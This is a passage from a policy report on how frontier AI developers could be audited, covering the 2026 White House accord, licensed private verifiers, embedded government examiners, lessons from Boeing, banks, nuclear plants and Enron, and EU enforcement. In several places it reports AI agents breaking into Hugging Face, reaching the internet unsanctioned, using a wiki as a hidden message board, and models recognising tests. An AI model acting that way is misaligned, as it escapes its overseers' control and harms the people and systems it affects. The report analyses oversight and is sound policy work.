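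Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Testing every minor variant of a model would waste the time of the few people able to do it, and a developer can't hire evaluators if there are none available. But the developer itself makes the first comparison between the two models. The second exception applies most often when evaluators are scarce, which is likely to be when models are changing fastest and outside tests would be most useful. The AI Office could limit the use of both exceptions by asking developers for the comparison or for proof that they searched for evaluators.

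An Illinois auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without testing any models. A European evaluator could test a model and still not know whether the company had followed its framework. A developer that operates in both places will eventually face both checks. Neither clearly covers a model like Internal Model 1, because the EU code concerns models that developers put on the market, and the Illinois auditor would examine internal models only as far as the company's framework and the law required.

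### The White House accord

The US government has meanwhile asked companies to arrange audits voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). Microsoft, which is developing its own models, did not sign.

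The document is less than 400 words long. The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) divides its commitments into four layers:

- internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team to monitor them
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work
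- a committee of the company's board to read the reports from both

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and to ensure that their systems do not hack others "in unintended ways", according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in New Vision.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and its own board reads the results. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies already took some of these steps or had promised to. The terms don't quite fit how Trump and Elon Musk of xAI described the accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported for Axios that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Musk described it as "grading each other's homework".

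The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Date |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own | 31 December 2026 |
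| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target only) | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, agree on very little work, and keep its promise even if the auditor never completed a report. The deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which the company writes itself. The audit would then check compliance with rules that the company may have written after hiring the auditor.

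There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asks who would punish a company that failed to comply and points out that an audit won't stop incidents. He also thinks companies can't simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation are growing. A state attorney general might treat a broken public promise as deception, and California makes that argument as part of its case against OpenAI. But "robust internal controls" is so vague that a court would struggle to decide whether a company had them.

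The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into regulation "over time". In the meantime, it could be useful if the companies published what their auditors saw and how long they spent. Legislators would then know how much work a first audit takes and which kinds of access companies refuse.

### Licensed private verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private, government-licensed checker. In the model promoted by Fathom, a US nonprofit, the government sets the safety outcomes, competing IVOs verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer for verification. In return, they get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. California's SB 813 would have added some legal immunity, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

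States have moved cautiously. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of whether a licensing scheme would be feasible and which state agency could run it, as set out in the General Assembly's *Chapter 426*. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom used to want the whole system to be voluntary, but now argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. This is sensible, because the companies most likely to cause a disaster may be the least likely to volunteer.

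The federal proposals would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require large developers to undergo two audits a year and have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, license the IVOs. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If each employee cost $500,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads, this budget would fund 200 people, but CAISI would also have to write standards and monitor foreign competitors.

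In July Obernolte produced a more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which separates the two kinds of check. A large developer would hire a third party each year to check that it complied with its own framework, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and practices were adequate.

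To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to approve every part of the plan. The IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

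Hired auditors often lack a strong reason to report bad news, but this rule gives the IVO one. A cautious IVO couldn't protect itself with a long list of vague warnings about every fault it could imagine, because it must also have recommended a remedy that would have worked.

The bill's definition of "acceptable" is more troubling. A model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its likelihood and size. Suppose an IVO estimated that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 10,000 people. The expected loss would be one life a year, and almost any model that helped doctors or drug researchers would pass. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year. No test can reliably tell such small probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the result would depend heavily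 on the IVO's guess and on how it counted the benefits.

Companies disagree about how independent their checkers should be. According to Fathom, Anthropic accepts that developers can't grade themselves and proposes licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards to keep developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors, with CAISI setting only the audit method. Fathom, which has campaigned for licensed IVOs for two years, considers OpenAI's version the weakest. The risk of shopping supports Fathom's view, since a fixed method narrows the differences between auditors but doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

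OpenAI has a better argument about what the checker should test. In guidance published in May, it stressed that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget around it. An IVO with a small computing budget could therefore badly underestimate what a model can do. Such an IVO would probably have missed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which came mostly from agents reasoning at great length.

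### Moving the work from government to private verifiers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that wants federal minimum standards, thinks no healthy market for IVOs exists yet and that one may never emerge. Its plan therefore starts with government examiners and brings in private ones only when they are ready.

In the first phase, the government does all the examinations. In the second, a developer undergoes two examinations in each area of risk, one by the government and one by an accredited IVO that the developer picks. In the third, two IVOs do the examinations, and the developer picks one while the government assigns the other. Each area would move between phases separately, so private firms might take on cyberattack testing years before they were ready to test for loss of control. A federal official would first have to certify, against fixed criteria, that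 enough qualified IVOs existed.

ARI expects government examiners to become skilled enough to do this work, but expects there to be too few of them. The third phase would require two examinations in each of five areas of risk, which makes ten per developer in every cycle, or 50 for five developers. The government would permanently do a share of the examinations in every area, to maintain its staff's skills and to repeat an IVO's work and compare the results. The FRONTIER Act would have a private IVO judge whether the largest companies' frameworks were adequate, a decision ARI reserves for the government.

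The second examiner makes shopping for a lenient IVO much less useful. If the developer's chosen IVO is certain to approve the weak framework from the earlier example, and the assigned one has a 30% chance of approving it, both will approve it only 30% of the time and they will disagree the other 70%. The regulator would review any marked disagreement, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

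ARI would also make IVOs less financially dependent on the companies they check. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the IVOs. IVOs would have to rotate between companies, and no IVO could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That limit is hard to set when the law covers only a handful of developers. With a limit of 25%, an IVO that did no other work would need at least four of them as clients, and losing any one would still be expensive. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

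An IVO could at first have some protection from lawsuits, to encourage new firms to enter the market, but it would lose that protection once the government relied on its work. Passing an examination would not give a developer any immunity.

This plan is weakest in its first phase, which gives the government the whole job when it has the least experience and the fewest staff. Without the funding and hiring powers that ARI asks for, the government would have too few examiners to do the checks or to judge whether any IVO was ready to take over.

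### Examiners who stay inside the company

ARI would also give each developer a dedicated government oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest US banks. The team would examine safety practices while other officials tested the models. Each group could find problems the other would miss. Testing may show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination may show that the company never ran the tests it had promised.

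The main reason for a permanent team is that it would be present whenever an incident occurred. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet on and off for 55 days before staff linked them to the break-in. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a 15% chance of arriving during that period, or about 30% with two evenly spaced visits. An annual auditor can read old records, but these would have been incomplete because rebuilding the software server wiped the agents' first notes.

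Being present doesn't guarantee that examiners will notice anything, since OpenAI's own managers were there too. The examiners would need to see internal alerts as they came in, attend reviews of outages, and talk to staff without a manager in the room. With that access, an examiner might have heard about the message board from people who had seen it, and then asked about it when the server failed.

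This closeness is also a risk, because people who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its view of what is normal, or hope to work there. ARI proposes rotating government teams as well as IVOs, and restricting job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. But new examiners need time to learn how a company works, and companies that train frontier models change quickly. The number of people needed is manageable. Six examiners at each of five companies would make 30, slightly fewer than the EU AI Office had in its evaluation unit in July 2026, though finding 30 people who understand the work well enough would be much harder than paying them.

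### Who watches the public checker?

A government examiner doesn't profit from a model's release, but the government may still want a particular result. On 8 November 2026, PBS News published *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the Associated Press said the arrangement had raised concerns about its independence.

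A White House could press its testers to play down a model's risks or to exaggerate them. Trump has promised never to stifle the growth of AI, and a serious finding against a leading American model would be unwelcome. But if his administration already blocks releases on unspecified criteria, as ARI reports, officials could also use a test result to hold back a company they disliked. Outsiders can't tell either kind of interference from an honest judgement while the criteria are secret. In September a coalition asked the administration to share with policymakers its framework for reviewing models, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the public must be able to oversee the government's own reviews.

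Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise but no power to regulate. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI. If Britain creates this regulator, it will have to decide whether to put the institute inside it.

One argument for keeping the institute separate from the regulator is that the institute depends on companies' cooperation. A developer may show an unfinished model to researchers who want to understand it, but may hesitate if the same people could fine it for what they find. Another argument is that the institute runs dangerous tests of its own. In July 2026, a model went beyond the scope of one of those tests and affected real people. If the institute had also been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself.

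Separating the testers from the regulator also has drawbacks. Two public bodies would compete for the same few experts, and a regulator without its own testers would have to rely on the institute's results or the company's. The argument that companies cooperate more readily with a separate institute is also weaker where the law can compel access, as it can in the EU, where the AI Office has both evaluators and enforcement powers. As long as access is voluntary, there is a good case for a separate institute that runs tests for the regulator on request.

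No public body that checks companies can be entirely free of politics, since politicians fund it and appoint its leaders. But a law can make interference harder to hide. ARI would tie the regulator's powers to criteria in the statute and have Congress's audit office review each part of the system. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A second testing body in another country would also help. The British institute already tests American models, and if it found a serious danger in one that CAISSI had passed, CAISSI would have to explain the difference.

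## What happened when other industries shared supervision with their regulators?

Regulators of aircraft, banks, nuclear plants and company accounts have relied for decades on the companies they supervise, or on checkers those companies pay. This has usually worked well, but it has also ended in two plane crashes, a nuclear disaster and some costly bankruptcies. Two theories of regulation that long predate the AI laws help explain why.

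### Rules that the company writes and the state enforces

The criminologist Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that companies write their own safety rules and that the state punish them for breaking those rules. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed this into a more detailed scheme in which each company drafts rules to fit its own operations. The regulator approves the draft, or sends it back if it falls short of minimum standards set by the legislature. The company then sets up an internal compliance group to enforce the rules. If managers overrule this group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime.

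California's SB 53 includes only part of this scheme. Large developers must write their own safety frameworks, and the state can seek civil penalties if they violate them, but no official approves the frameworks and no compliance director has to report being overruled.

The case for giving companies so much of the work is that insiders can inspect more thoroughly. Braithwaite studied an American drug company whose headquarters sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year. That is at least 30 inspector-days a year, compared with the government's one, and the company's inspectors were often better trained.

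Ayres and Braithwaite expect the arrangement to work only if the company is big enough to support an independent compliance group and the regulator still makes some inspections of its own. The regulator also needs a range of penalties, which they picture as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, then warning letters, fines, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. If the regulator's only penalty is closing a company down, it will hardly ever do so, and the company knows this. Companies also have reason to delay when the regulator has no serious penalty, because negotiating costs less than complying. By this standard SB 53 is weak, since the state can seek fines but has no licence to suspend.

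They also concede that nobody can fully guarantee the compliance group's independence. Managers who can't overrule it may still cut its budget.

### Planning as a legal duty

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) asked when a regulator should require companies to plan, instead of prescribing a technology or a result. Under management-based regulation, a company must analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them, and it usually has to follow the plan. They expect this to suit industries where companies or their technology vary too much for a single technical rule, and where results are too hard to measure for a performance limit. Frontier AI has both features. But the regulator must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one and to punish companies that fail to plan properly or follow through.

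A simple calculation shows how enforcement can backfire. Suppose a company thinks a safety review has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that would save it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will pay for any review that costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator will make companies fix whatever they find, and the review also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix. The expected result is now 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, a loss of $100,000, so the company would rather not look. A law that makes companies fix problems but doesn't enforce the search for them therefore discourages them from searching. An AI developer that must hold back a model after a bad test result has the same reason to test less thoroughly, unless someone competent checks how hard it tried to find problems.

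American meat plants show how difficult it is to check whether a safety plan is adequate. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to identify the points where meat could become contaminated, set a limit for each point and monitor it. Government inspectors were present in every plant, but when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, including 42 whose analysis of their hazards was incomplete. The resident inspectors could check whether a plant complied with its plan, but they generally didn't know enough about microbes to judge whether the plan was adequate. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

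Salmonella contamination of meat still fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes, but the figures do suggest that incomplete plans can be better than none.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. The FAA office that supervised them had 47 staff, according to World of Aviation. American aviation became very safe under this system. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

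In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor gave it wrong readings. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The report also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence.

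Some of those employees knew things that the FAA needed to know. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the regulator. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, although federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA and had no legal duty to do so.

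Even when the FAA had technical expertise, it did not always help. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that congressional investigators found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on design issues. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the inspector general's findings broadly agree with it. Boeing and the FAA said the plane had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault.

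The FAA also had the power to ground the plane and was slow to use it. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the work to return the plane to service.

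In December 2020, Congress changed the rules for letting aircraft manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but kept the practice. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this role, and sets penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical design features until it has itself checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

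These changes addressed the right problems but have not fully solved them. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the act reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the employees who act for the FAA. In January, a section of fuselage had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The FAA responded by grounding similar planes for inspection and refusing to let Boeing increase production. The production limit is a good example of a penalty in the middle of the pyramid, severe enough to hurt Boeing but mild enough for the FAA to keep in force for many months.

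### Examiners inside the largest banks

US regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks, an arrangement that Americans for Responsible Innovation would copy for AI companies. There is some evidence that close supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, which received more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans, and did not grow more slowly or earn less. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has an interest in the answer, but their comparison is sensible.

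Examiners who work inside a company can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, while about 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the trading unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank's routine reports to the regulator had included such breaches, but nobody followed them up. The bank had also changed how it calculated its risk, which halved the reported figure.

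Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, was too small for the most intensive supervision. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as its assets tripled in two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion. Even so, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022, but they had not finished it when the bank collapsed, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion.

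The supervisors had expertise and access, and the bank did not choose or pay individual examiners. But the supervisors lacked the will to escalate. The review attributed this partly to a 2018 law and to the Federal Reserve's own policies, which had lowered requirements for banks of this size and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the supervisors stayed at the base of the pyramid while the bank kept negotiating.

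Silicon Valley Bank had also made its interest-rate risk look smaller, instead of reducing it, by changing the assumptions in its model. JPMorgan's new calculation had the same effect. AI developers also choose their own danger thresholds and tests, so an examiner should look more closely whenever a developer changes them.

### Nuclear operators and the power to shut them down

International nuclear safety principles make the operator primarily responsible for safety, while the state licenses and inspects the plant. This division is partly out of necessity. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that US officials monitored only 1% or 2% of the safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close.

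In November 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of December for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The operator objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only an inner lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

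In Japan the regulator was even less independent, since it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The company that owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant had designed the plant's defences for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not tell the regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a wave of roughly that height caused three meltdowns. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that calls this kind of failure "strategic overlooking", in which an organisation follows its formal procedures while avoiding uncomfortable knowledge.

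Nuclear power is also the best example of companies supervising one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each one. The utilities had a strong reason to be strict, because another accident anywhere could have ended the industry. Yet the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant changed its management only after the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987.

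The leaders who signed the White House accord in September 2026 also spoke of companies policing one another. AI developers have a weaker common interest than nuclear operators, since one developer's accident might lead to rules for all of them but might also remove a competitor. The accord also lacks the backing of a regulator with clear legal power to shut them down.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

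Public companies in the United States must hire an outside auditor to check their accounts. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen risked losing all of that income if it questioned Enron's accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

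When Enron went bankrupt in 2001, the auditing profession supervised itself, with large firms reviewing one another's work. Within weeks, Enron's auditor, Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review, which its rival Deloitte had conducted.

Congress ended this system in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for it, so audit firms can't reduce its budget. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors. The board is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for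 AI.

The threat of inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign audit firms that the board could inspect with firms in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The firms open to inspection were more likely to report that a client might not survive or had weak financial controls. Even so, the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

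Congress kept one part of the old system, in which the audited company pays its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's environmental regulator and covered audits of several hundred factories. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly selected group, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much was due to the source of the money. An AI law could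 adopt all the changes together, so this limitation hardly matters. The plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation already includes a central fund, some assigned examiners and repeated tests.

An honest audit can still be too narrow. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. The bank had disclosed much of the loss on its bonds in the notes to those accounts, as the rules required. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer had followed its framework without examining whether its systems were safe.

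### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference between aviation and AI is speed. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017, for a design based on a 1967 plane. OpenAI began training its new research models in May and June 2026, and by July they had broken into Hugging Face. Even in aviation, the rules lagged behind the new technology added to old designs. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations. It still lists as open its recommendation to update the rule for adding new technology to existing models.

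Speed does not rule out approving companies' plans in advance, though. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, US mine safety officials, who approve each mine's plan for holding up its roof, needed a couple of working days for a routine plan and up to 30 for an innovative one. At 200 working days a year each, the EU AI Office's 36 evaluators could approve 240 plans that took 30 days apiece. If a plan for an AI model took ten times as long, they could still approve 24 a year, enough for the roughly 18 models above the EU's threshold. That is not an absurd amount of work, although approving 24 plans would leave the evaluators no time for anything else.

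They would lack a settled way to judge the plans. A mine official can calculate whether a roof will hold. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of a plane's systems to be so unlikely that engineers aim for fewer than one per billion flight hours. To show that a design meets this target, engineers use the known failure rate of each part, give important parts independent backups, and calculate the chance that everything fails together. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates and a second copy is likely to make the same mistakes. Kierans and colleagues do cite research in which hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices uncovered problems in machine-learning systems. But those methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain useful, whereas a plane's design is largely fixed by the time it carries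 passengers.

Unlike some AI models, planes and reactors also can't recognise a test and behave differently during it. Their regulators can learn from decades of accidents, while an AI regulator has only a few incidents to study, most of them from 2026.

The comparison with AI is closest where the certification of the 737 MAX failed. Boeing's engineers could calculate how often a sensor would break, but they had to assume how a startled pilot would respond, and they assumed wrongly. AI developers rely on similar assumptions throughout their work, for example that a model did not recognise a test, that a monitor will notice an escape, or that a person will react to an alarm in time. Even without a perfect test of pilots, Congress required the FAA to check the assumptions itself before handing the rest of the work to the manufacturer. An AI regulator could have the same duty.

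## How do the European Union and China divide the work?

The European Union and China both leave most of the testing to companies, but their officials step in at different times. A developer can release a model in the EU without asking permission, though the European Commission may demand documents, test the model and order changes. In China, a company must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. That review mostly concerns what the chatbot says, while the EU's rules for the most capable models also cover cyberattacks and loss of control.

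### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models start at a fairly low level of computation. Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter rules begin at 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many.

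Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also tell the companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

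In the hospital example, the software firm would have a right to documentation that lets it understand the model's limits. The Act doesn't specifically require the developer to mention that the model guesses at missing units, but a developer that knew this would find it hard to justify leaving it out.

A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission would consider evidence such as the model's test results and number of users. Designation lets the EU cover a model that needed little training but becomes highly capable when it reasons at length.

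Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model and the buildings and computers that hold it, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises. The systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

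### A code that companies helped to write

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In this fairly pure form of co-regulation, independent experts led the drafting, about 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part, and the Commission then approved the result.

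The code also covers who does what inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of research own it, and an internal auditor provide the assurance. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This gives the AI Office some grounds to object if managers cut a compliance group's budget, as Ayres and Braithwaite feared they might.

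A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other adequate way that it meets them. The Act reserves its formal presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Martino Lena's description of signing as creating a "presumption of compliance" is therefore a little too strong, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

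Signing has practical benefits, though. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and that other developers can expect more requests for information. It can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Because the code is voluntary, these companies don't have to use its methods, but the Commission can ask each of them what it does instead. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the AI Office, interprets the office's first requests as a sign that it expects companies to explain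 this.

### From a letter to a recall

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, wherever they have their headquarters.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
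| 93 | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a systemic risk needs serious concerns from an Article 92 evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of any larger turnover exceeds it. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

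Cornelißen adds that a structured dialogue usually comes before an order under Article 93. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This process resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties, and it carries the risk that the regulator will fail to escalate, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. A deadline for the dialogue would reduce that risk.

### The first four months of enforcement

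The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

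Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission then said that the company had filed an incident report about this, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even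 recall AI models".

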